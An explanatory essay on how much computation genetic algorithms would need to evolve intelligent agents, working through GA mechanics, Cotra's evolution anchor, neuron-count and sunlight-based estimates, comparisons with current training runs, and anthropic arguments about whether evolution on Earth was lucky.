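# How long genetic algorithms would need to evolve intelligent agents, and how complex their environment must be

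## Genetic algorithms and the argument that they could produce intelligence

A genetic algorithm is a computer search that keeps a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly copies the better ones with random changes. John Holland first described the method in the 1960s and developed it with students and colleagues at the University of Michigan. According to Mitchell's *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), Holland wanted to understand how adaptation happens in nature and to bring the same mechanisms into computers. Engineers have since used genetic algorithms to lay out circuits, schedule factory work and set the weights of neural networks.

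Natural selection produced the human brain, and some writers have argued from this that a genetic algorithm run on a large enough scale could produce a machine as intelligent as a person. The idea is attractive because nobody would first have to work out how intelligence works. Programmers would need only a population of agents, an environment to test them in, and enough computing power. It is much less clear how much computing power they would need and what sort of environment would be suitable.

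### One generation by hand

A genetic algorithm builds each candidate from a genome, a string of symbols that in the simplest case are 0s and 1s. It starts with a population of random genomes, then repeats the following steps. It evaluates each candidate by testing it once and scoring it with a rule called the fitness function. It selects parents at random, with better scorers more likely to be chosen, and can select the same parent more than once. It then applies crossover, which cuts two parents' genomes at the same random point and swaps the parts after the cut, and mutation, which flips an occasional bit at random. The offspring replace the old population, completing one generation. Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 or more generations.

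TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, a page of teaching notes from an American high school, applies this to finding the whole number from 0 to 31 with the largest square, a problem small enough for pencil and paper. Each genome is one of these numbers written in five bits, and coin tosses generate the first four.

| Genome | Number | Fitness (the square) | Share of total fitness | Expected copies | Actual copies |
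|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 1 |

The third genome leaves no copies and the second leaves two. Suppose 01101 mates with one copy of 11000, and the cut falls after the fourth bit. Swapping the last bits gives 01100 and 11001, which are 12 and 25. The other copy of 11000 mates with 10011, and the cut falls after the second bit. That gives 11011 and 10000, which are 27 and 16. In one generation, average fitness has risen from 292.5 to 438.5, and the best score from 576 to 729.

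The best genome, 11011, is now one bit away from the answer, 11111. But only one of the four genomes, 01100, still has a 1 in the third place. It has 8 percent of the total fitness, so there is about a 71 percent chance that it won't be picked in any of the next four draws. If it dies out, crossover can't bring that 1 back, because crossover only swaps bits that already exist in the population. Only mutation can, which is why Holland regarded mutation as a kind of insurance against the loss of variety. At a mutation rate of one in a thousand per bit, Mitchell's example of a typical small value, the right flip would take about 250 generations to appear in a population of four, but would appear about four times per generation in a population of 4,000.

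### Evolving an agent

An agent needs an environment because the effects of its actions depend on what is around it. To evolve an agent, the programmer has the genome encode a controller, which determines what the agent does next based on what it senses. The genome might specify a table of rules, for example, or the connection strengths of a neural network. In some experiments it also encodes a body. The program places the agent in an environment, lets it act for a number of steps, and computes its fitness from its behavior. The environment here means everything the agent interacts with during the test, including any other agents.

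Mitchell gives a simple example of a genetic algorithm that does not quite produce an intelligent agent. A robot must cross a room to an exit in at most 100 moves, each of them forward, backward, left or right. Two bits specify a move, so a genome of 200 bits specifies a whole route, and fitness depends on how close to the exit the robot finishes. The algorithm evolves a fixed list of movements, so the robot would drive into a wall that had been moved into its path.

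Robert Axelrod's experiments in the 1980s, which Mitchell describes, evolved strategies that react to another player's moves. Axelrod used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. Players earn three points each if both cooperate and one point each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets five points and the other gets none. Each genome listed a response to each of the 64 possible histories of the last three turns, plus six bits of imaginary history to determine the first moves. The genome therefore had 70 bits, which allows 2^70 possible strategies, or about 10^21.

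Each run had a population of 20 and lasted 50 generations, so it tested only 1,000 strategies. In his first experiment, Axelrod scored each strategy by its results against eight fixed strategies that people had written for an earlier tournament. Most of the strategies that evolved resembled TIT FOR TAT, the simple rule that had won that tournament by cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. The algorithm often found strategies that scored substantially higher than TIT FOR TAT.

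This is impressive for a search that looked at so small a fraction of the possibilities, but Mitchell points out that the top scorers had specialized in exploiting the weaknesses of several of those eight opponents. There is no reason to expect them to do as well against others. In a second experiment, Axelrod kept the genome and procedure the same but had the strategies play one another, a setup called coevolution, in which each candidate is part of the others' environment. Uncooperative strategies took over at first, but after some 10 to 20 generations the trend reversed, and strategies that repaid cooperation and punished defection spread through the population.

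### What a run costs

The natural unit for costing such a search is the evaluation, one test of one candidate. Its price depends on how long the test lasts and how much calculation each moment of it takes. Computer scientists count calculation in FLOP, short for floating-point operations: one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measures the total work in a job, and FLOP/s, the number of operations a machine performs per second, measures speed. The cost of a run is then

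$$\text{total FLOP} = \text{generations} \times \text{population} \times \text{steps per evaluation} \times (\text{controller FLOP per step} + \text{environment FLOP per step})$$

The formula ignores the work of copying and mutating genomes, which is usually trivial beside the testing.

A controller with 1,000 connections, each needing one multiplication and one addition per step, requires 2,000 FLOP per step. If a crude physical simulation of the agent's body and the ground beneath it requires another 18,000, each step takes 20,000 FLOP. A test of 1,000 steps then takes 2 × 10^7 FLOP, a generation of 200 agents takes 4 × 10^9, and 500 generations take 2 × 10^12. A modest computer running at 10^9 FLOP/s would finish in 2,000 seconds, a little over half an hour.

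These numbers are made up, but they show what uses most of the computation. Making the agents' controller ten times larger would nearly double the total, while making the simulated world ten times more detailed would multiply it by nine. Using 200 such computers, one per agent, would cut the time to ten seconds, but adding more would not reduce it further, because each generation must wait for the one before it.

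Estimates for evolution as a whole are so large and uncertain that people quote them in orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^12 is three orders of magnitude above 10^9.

### If blind evolution could do it

The earlier, looser argument draws on natural evolution and does not involve running genetic algorithms. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) argues that if something evolved naturally, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Evolution and engineering, he reasoned, face the same search problem. The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so both have to build complicated devices in stages. For a device of 20 parts with ten options each, searching for the whole design at once means 10^20 combinations, while fixing the parts in four groups of five means 4 × 10^5. A brain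 that evolved must therefore be reachable by manageable stages, and Moravec thought the octopus, whose large brain evolved separately from those of vertebrates, suggested that the route was not very narrow. He drew a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a short critique from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputes a related paper by Moravec. It expresses doubt that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. It also remarks that evolution seems to have spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps on single cells that did not yet reproduce sexually. This may help Moravec's case, since engineers would not need to repeat the evolution of the cell.

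*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues from historical data that the date when engines matched bird muscle in power per unit of weight was a good guide to when aeroplanes would arrive. An imaginary sceptic in the essay worries that engineers might have to repeat the immense number of trials evolution took to produce a bird, but that worry was wrong about flight. This one success is only weak evidence that engineers could also skip evolution's trials when building intelligence.

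Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution produced it, people can produce it within centuries. He concluded that they will, barring disasters or a decision not to. He listed possible objections, including that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck or a history too complex to duplicate, but still thought the argument made a prima facie case. In his 2012 reply to critics, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he was more guarded and gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, behind the argument that engineers could copy a human brain in software. He still insisted that artificial evolution need not retrace the history of life on Earth, because any process that ends in an intelligent system would do.

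Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, call this kind of reasoning the argument from problem difficulty. In their version, evolution produced human intelligence, so producing it is "non-hard" for evolution; what is non-hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers; and engineers will probably do what is not extremely difficult before too long. They grant the last step. The step from evolution to engineers depends on optimism about human ingenuity, and evolution provides no evidence about that. Someone optimistic enough about engineers would expect them to solve even problems that defeat evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument.

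### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Shulman and Bostrom's second argument replaces ingenuity with computing power. Their premises, slightly reworded, are these:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If evolution did bring it about, then the task is non-hard for processes of that kind.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough for genetic algorithms to match, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation power of the natural selection that led to us, provided that the process was non-hard.

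The conclusion is that people will soon be able to run genetic algorithms that produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

In this argument, intelligence is "non-hard" if a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so that most planets with life end up with intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom contrast this with a world in which evolution needs extraordinary luck, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops intelligence. "Optimisation power" is a vaguer term, but they measure it by counting the computation that nervous systems have performed.

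If engineers build a human-level system by some method other than a genetic algorithm, the conclusion of the argument from problem difficulty will be true, but the claim about genetic algorithms will have no more support than before. A human-level system evolved by a genetic algorithm would show that both are true, since it would also be an engineering success.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second, that evolving intelligence did not take extraordinary luck, is harder to check than it looks because of an observation selection effect. Any observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. If the second premise is false, simulating one Earth is not enough, and the total from the formula for the computation required has to be multiplied by the number of planets needed to get a success.

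The third premise can be split into parts using the cost formula. Hopes for this premise came largely from the growth of computing. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than the capacity of nervous systems did during evolution, and was by then doubling every year. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that it grew tenfold every 6.7 years, or doubled about every two years. A gain of ten orders of magnitude takes 33 years at Moravec's rate and 67 at theirs. Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward rerun of evolution would be out of reach even after another century of such growth, so the premise depends on shortcuts.

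Whether that judgement holds depends first on how much computation animal brains have done, which corresponds to everything in the formula except the environment. More generations raise the total and also limit how quickly a run can finish, so the speed of selection affects whether intelligence could evolve "on a human timescale". The judgement also depends on what engineers could skip. For example, a programmer who selects directly for intelligence does not have to evolve immune systems. Such shortcuts could shrink every term. Shulman and Bostrom's figure omits the remaining term, the computation needed to simulate the environment. They counted neurons but not bodies or surroundings, arguing that an abstract world requiring much less computation might serve as well or better.

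That last suggestion also bears on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise is only that intelligence is non-hard to evolve under conditions like those on Earth. A genetic algorithm could use as much computation as evolution did and still not produce intelligence if its environment didn't reward thinking, or if its evolution wasn't open-ended and the population soon stopped producing new forms. Axelrod's first population faced eight opponents that never changed, so a strategy that had learned to exploit them had little left to gain.

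## The computation performed by animal brains over evolutionary history

In nature, an animal's life corresponds to a fitness evaluation in a genetic algorithm, and its nervous system does much of the computation. Estimates of the computation evolution used therefore usually multiply the number of neurons by the computation each performs per second and by the time nervous systems have existed. None of these factors is well known. The most quoted estimate is 10^41 FLOP, but defensible assumptions give totals from about 10^38 to more than 10^51 FLOP.

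### Counting insect neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first count organisms. The world contains about 5 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other simple cells without a nucleus), but only about 10^19 insects and fewer than 10^10 people. If the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, the prokaryotes can be left out. Shulman and Bostrom then count neurons instead of animals, because testing an intelligent agent plausibly means simulating its brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

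Shulman and Bostrom base the neuron count on insects, which dominate animal life on land. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. If every insect had as many neurons as a fruit fly, a deliberately generous assumption, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiply this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (tiny crustaceans), for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total. Before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, so they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

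The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behavior of a real neuron, takes 1.2 million. A multicompartmental model, which divides each neuron into many connected segments, takes three to four orders of magnitude more than that. A model that treats groups of neurons as units can take only 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, two to three orders of magnitude less than the simple model.

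Shulman and Bostrom ask how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. It would have to run all 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than real time, which takes 10^34 times the FLOP/s needed to simulate one neuron in real time. Multiplying this speed by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year gives the totals in the last column, which would be the same for any deadline because a slower computer would run for proportionally longer.

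| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but only the high end matches their inputs. For 10^31 to be right, simulating a neuron would have to take one operation every thousand seconds, a thousandth of what their least demanding model requires. They may have subtracted the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice, though they do not explain the figure. In total FLOP, the printed low end is about 3 × 10^38 and the corrected one is about 3 × 10^41.

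Their conclusion that a century of progress in computing would not be enough depends on this correction. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote was Japan's K computer, at 10^16 FLOP/s. If speed grows tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assume, the fastest computer would reach about 10^31 FLOP/s after a century. That is almost exactly the printed low end, but three orders of magnitude below the corrected low end of 10^34.

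### The evolution anchor

The figure of 10^41 comes from a forecast of AI progress by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared the task with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all animal brains from the first neurons to modern humans. It would be the right comparison if AI designers' methods were about as efficient as natural selection. Her calculation was

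$$10^{16}\text{ seconds} \times 10^{21}\text{ animals} \times 10^{4}\text{ FLOP/s per animal} = 10^{41}\text{ FLOP}$$

To estimate how long nervous systems have existed, Cotra reasoned that they probably arose at about the time animals split from other complex life, because nearly all animals have neurons. A database of such splits dates this one to about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

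The other two factors describe nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any moment. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and Cotra assumed that it performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. At that rate, the world's nematodes together perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people perform nearly as much, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, at her estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. But there have been billions of people only very recently, whereas animals with tiny nervous systems have probably always been about as numerous as they are now. Cotra concluded that the average ancestor was tiny, and used the nematode to represent it.

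Cotra's estimate leaves out insects, on which Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate entirely. The omission probably matters little. The nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure implies about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. If insect neurons perform as much computation, and every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, then insects perform about three times as much computation as nematodes. If the typical insect has only 3,000 neurons, they perform about a tenth as much. Either way, including insects would multiply Cotra's total by at most about four.

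How much computation each neuron performs is far more uncertain. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 review of criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt point out that the estimates for a human brain in Cotra's source run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Cotra uses 10^15, which is towards the lower end. If the figure for nematodes is uncertain by the same factors, the evolution anchor could be anywhere from 10^38 to nearly 10^48 FLOP. This covers most of the range in the table above, and both ranges are wide because nobody knows how much of what a neuron does a simulation has to reproduce.

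Cotra wrote that she had not investigated the inputs very thoroughly, and she allowed for a spread of about five orders of magnitude in how much computation training would need relative to the anchor, with more room for lower requirements than for higher ones. She kept the distribution centred on 10^41 even though she expected engineers to search more efficiently than evolution did, partly because she might have undercounted evolution's computation. Her count starts with the first neurons, so it omits the evolution that led to them. For early animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might also take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

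In *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015) estimate that cells perform more than 10^24 nucleotide operations per second, each roughly the reading of one letter of DNA. Counting each operation as one FLOP would add about a tenth to Cotra's figure for nematodes. But simulating the chemistry behind each operation would take far more than one FLOP, and prokaryotes had been performing these operations for some three billion years before animals appeared. Whether to include DNA operations depends on whether a run has to start before nervous systems evolved. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum for the view that evolution made some progress relevant to AI before then, in how it organised the genome.

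Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 percent in her forecast, and another 10 percent to the possibility that even more computation would be needed. She did not go higher partly because AI systems had already learned things that animals evolved to do, such as recognising objects, with vastly less computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. By her figures, all the animals on Earth together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second, so if training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

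This is a good argument against using the anchor for systems like AlphaStar, which learned by gradient descent, a method that computes how each parameter of a network affects its error and adjusts them all accordingly. The argument is much weaker for genetic algorithms, which have no such information about which changes will help. For someone who wants to rerun evolution, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the search is about as efficient as natural selection.

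### Estimates from sunlight

Another approach uses the sunlight reaching Earth to set an upper limit on how much computation evolution can have done, which doesn't require counting animals. Computation takes energy, and nearly all the energy available to life comes from the sun. Ege Erdil makes this argument in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, an online post about Cotra's forecast.

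The argument relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit means that a memory that could have held either a 0 or a 1 ends up in the same state whichever it held. The physical world cannot simply lose that distinction, so it has to reappear as disorder somewhere else, in the form of heat. The least energy this can take is

$$E = kT\ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At 3 K, about the temperature of the space into which Earth radiates its heat, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^-23 joules.

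Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's steps. Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which would pay for 10^47 erasures a year at 3 K. Erdil then makes four reductions:

- Earth's surface is at about 300 K, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which takes off two or three.
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the Landauer limit, which takes off four or five.
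- Most of the energy Earth receives plays no part in evolution, which takes off two or three.

The reductions come to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil settles on a reduction of 11, which gives 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

The energy budget is the only number here that anyone knows well. Erdil agreed in the discussion below his post that the bound is very loose, but argued that a loose bound is much easier to justify than a tight one for a poorly understood physical process. The method has the advantage of covering everything on Earth that processes information, including the insects and cells that Cotra left out. But the reductions are guesses, so 10^45 is not a strict upper limit. It also applies only to the computation that nature performed. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so a computer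 imitating evolution might need more.

In their spreadsheet *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten the bound by replacing the Landauer limit with a human's energy efficiency. They measured that efficiency in two ways. The caloric approach divides the energy in a person's food by the FLOP their brain performs, and the brain energy approach counts only the energy the brain uses. Most sunlight powers no computation, so a joule of sunlight must on average produce less computation than a joule used by a person. Applying the human rate to all of Earth's sunlight should therefore give an upper bound. They report bounds of 2 × 10^40 FLOP from the caloric approach and 6 × 10^40 from the brain energy approach, both a little below Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are much lower, about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

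These figures look far too low for the method. A brain uses about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. One year's energy of 4 × 10^24 joules would therefore support 2 × 10^38 FLOP, and a billion years' would support 2 × 10^47. Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess of 9 × 10^37 is almost exactly what one year would give after removing the 52 percent of sunlight that they say Earth reflects or the atmosphere absorbs. The caloric figure also matches a single year. They seem to have left the billion years out of the calculation. Including them would raise the best guesses to between 10^46 and 10^47 FLOP and the upper bounds to more than 10^49, well above Erdil's figure. The work was a draft, written part-time over two months, and it does not give a good reason to revise 10^41 downwards.

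### The gap between evolution and present training runs

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation used in AI, estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By Cotra's estimate, animal brains together performed this much computation every 50 seconds. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10^14 times larger than Grok 4's training run.

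Epoch also estimates that the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the time needed to close the gap would be

$$\frac{\ln(2 \times 10^{14})}{\ln 5} \approx 20\text{ years}$$

Epoch's range for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives 24 and 18 years. The choice of compute estimate matters little, because at fivefold growth each extra order of magnitude adds only 1.4 years. Erdil's 10^45 FLOP would take 26 years, and the highest estimate in the neuron table, ten orders of magnitude above Cotra's figure, would take about 36.

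None of these numbers is a forecast, because fivefold growth cannot last that long. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, and thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer, unless developers compensate with more chips. Growth has also come from higher spending. Cotra used a price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2020, which she considered optimistic. At that price, 10^41 FLOP would cost 10^24 dollars, about ten billion times the world's annual economic output. Cheaper computing would therefore have to close nearly all of the gap, which would take 96 years at the rate of hardware improvement Shulman and Bostrom assumed.

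Energy is an even harder limit. A computer as efficient as the human brain would need 2 × 10^27 joules to perform 10^41 FLOP, which is Earth's whole energy budget for 500 years. Animals could perform this much computation because they had hundreds of millions of years. A computer at room temperature that reached the Landauer limit, with 100 erasures per FLOP, would still need 3 × 10^22 joules, about 50 times the energy that people now use in a year. The known way around the Landauer limit is reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, but no one has built a large reversible computer. A run the size of the evolution anchor is therefore unlikely to happen within twenty years, and may never be practical on Earth. These figures exclude the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, or to repeat the run if evolution on Earth was lucky. Genetic algorithms will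 almost certainly have to use much less computation than evolution did if they are to produce intelligence.

### How the 2020 forecast turned out

Cotra's forecast combined the evolution anchor with several others. Three of the others assume a neural network somewhat larger than the human brain and differ in their "horizon", which is roughly how long the network has to act before anyone can tell how well it did. Each anchor implies a typical amount of training computation, and Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them.

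| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human childhood and youth | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Information in the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months to years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

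She then estimated when someone would be able to afford each amount of computation, and her forecast centred on the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her estimate to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the original forecast when it was new, returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right about most things, above all that AI would improve through steady growth in computation, but that a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

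Alexander traces most of the error to algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra had said she spent less time on this than on any other part of her model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a system from 2012 had halved about every 16 months, and assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be somewhat slower. According to Alexander, she estimated that methods were improving by about 30 percent a year, when the true figure was about 200 percent.

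His numbers come from a review by John Crox, who used Epoch's data to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Both versions had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the improvement in methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030. A forecast cannot confirm that the rest of the model was right.

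The evolution anchor contributed almost nothing to the error. Alexander gives its value as 10^45 FLOP, which is Erdil's figure rather than Cotra's, but this mistake does not affect his analysis. Cotra's middle estimate falls among the networks with a horizon of hours to days, far below the evolution anchor at either value. Alexander reports that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that using only the hours-to-days anchor would barely change the result. The evolution anchor mainly affects the late end of the forecast, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even 10^41 FLOP were not enough.

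The advances since 2020 have not tested the anchor either, because they came mostly from networks trained by gradient descent. How quickly those networks improved is not evidence of how much computation a genetic algorithm would need.

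## Whether evolution on Earth was lucky

The evolution anchor, 10^41 FLOP, is the amount of computation in a single run of evolution that succeeded. A genetic algorithm that did the same amount of computation might fail. Earth's success is poor evidence about how likely failure is, because of the observation selection effect.

Shulman compares intelligence with sonar in the lecture slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* If sonar were extraordinarily hard to evolve, people would most likely find themselves on a planet without it, so its existence on Earth is good evidence that it isn't that hard. The same inference fails for intelligence, because nobody can find themselves on a planet where intelligence never evolved.

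The objection amounts to a correction to the estimate. If a run succeeds with probability *p*, someone who keeps starting fresh runs until one succeeds will need 1/*p* runs on average, so

$$\text{expected total FLOP} = \frac{\text{FLOP per run}}{p}$$

If the probability *p* that a run succeeds is one in a thousand, the average computation needed for a success rises from 10^41 FLOP to 10^44. A thousand runs have only a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and reaching 95 percent takes about 3,000. With enough computers, the runs can be done in parallel and take no longer than one. But if *p* is 10^-1000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's extreme case, the average is 10^1041 FLOP, which no conceivable computer could perform.

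The relevant *p* is the chance of success from the point where the run starts. Cotra's count of 10^41 begins with the first neurons. If all of evolution's luck came before then, for example in the origin of life, a programmer who starts with simple nervous systems does not need that luck again, and the count needs no correction.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom apply the two leading rules for such inferences to evolution and get very different answers.

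Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that a person's existence is itself evidence for theories on which many observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that God tosses a coin, then creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. By SSA alone, someone who discovers she is in room 7 should think heads a hundred times as likely as tails, since heads puts everyone in the first ten rooms and tails puts only 1 percent of people there. Adding SIA makes the odds even, because tails creates a hundred times as many people, which exactly offsets the evidence from her room number.

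Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the existence of human intelligence is not evidence about how hard it was to evolve. Every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard. Other traits are still informative. Suppose sonar exists on either 1 percent or 100 percent of planets with observers, and both are equally likely beforehand. Finding sonar on Earth then makes the 100 percent hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1 percent hypothesis.

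The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly favors easy evolution. A universe where most planets with life produce intelligence has 10^1000 times as many civilizations as one where evolution needs Shulman and Bostrom's extreme luck, so SIA multiplies the odds in favor of the first universe by 10^1000. They calculate that even if all other evidence favored the second universe by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should still bet ten billion dollars to win one cent that evolution is easy.

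SIA reaches this confident conclusion from almost no biology. It also implies that anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must become certain of it, which many people find unacceptable. SIA doesn't favor the easiest evolution imaginable, because people evolved late in Earth's history and see no aliens. Shulman and Bostrom add that advanced civilizations might run enormous numbers of simulated people. Once a universe had enough civilizations to use most of its resources, further ones would then add few observers. They conclude that SIA allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. A correction by a factor of a thousand or a million is therefore possible even for someone who accepts SIA. Anyone who rejects it has to look at Earth's history.

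### Intelligence that evolved more than once

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in the observers' own line of ancestors. A trait that also evolved in other lines probably didn't need much luck. Nautilus' *We Might Not Be So Strange* gives the eye as an example, since biologists think it evolved independently many times.

Shulman and Bostrom apply this to clever animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows split from those of humans about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100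 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

These cases are strong evidence against the idea that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain takes extraordinary luck. Shulman thinks they leave three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a worm. The step from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's may be hard. Or evolution may have been lucky earlier, in producing a common ancestor whose nervous system was unusually easy to extend.

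Eyes show how a common ancestor could matter in this way. Human, octopus and fly eyes differ greatly, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once, so the record doesn't show that they were easy to evolve. Computer models predict the behavior of single neurons well, which suggests that programmers already know most of what matters about them, though the models could still leave out something subtle.

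Crows and elephants may also share some later luck with people. If large brains became an advantage on land only after an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs, all three owe their intelligence to the same accident. Octopus intelligence is harder to explain this way.

This evidence doesn't extend to human intelligence, which only one lineage has reached. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that this could be true even if the step is easy, because the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second. Humans have driven other species extinct, including all other hominids, and firmly occupy the position of dominant tool user. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that evolution might not be able to build on a crow's intelligence. Similarly, chess programs beat people at chess, but with methods that don't extend easily to other tasks.

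### The timing of hard steps

Evolution took about four-fifths of Earth's habitable period to produce people. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from this that intelligent life is rare. Biologists cannot estimate how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and there is no obvious reason for it to be close to the several billion years that the sun keeps a planet habitable. The typical time is probably either much shorter or much longer than that. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared early. They appeared late, so the typical time is probably much longer, and Earth was lucky to produce intelligent life while it was still habitable.

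Carter thought the delay came from a few "hard steps", each expected to take longer than the whole habitable period. He proposed the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as hard steps. According to Nautilus, others have since suggested the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular animals.

The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain the surprising consequence. Suppose people have an hour to pick several locks in a row by trial and error. One lock takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, so almost everyone fails. In the rare successes, the two locks take about equally long on average, and so would a lock that normally takes a million years.

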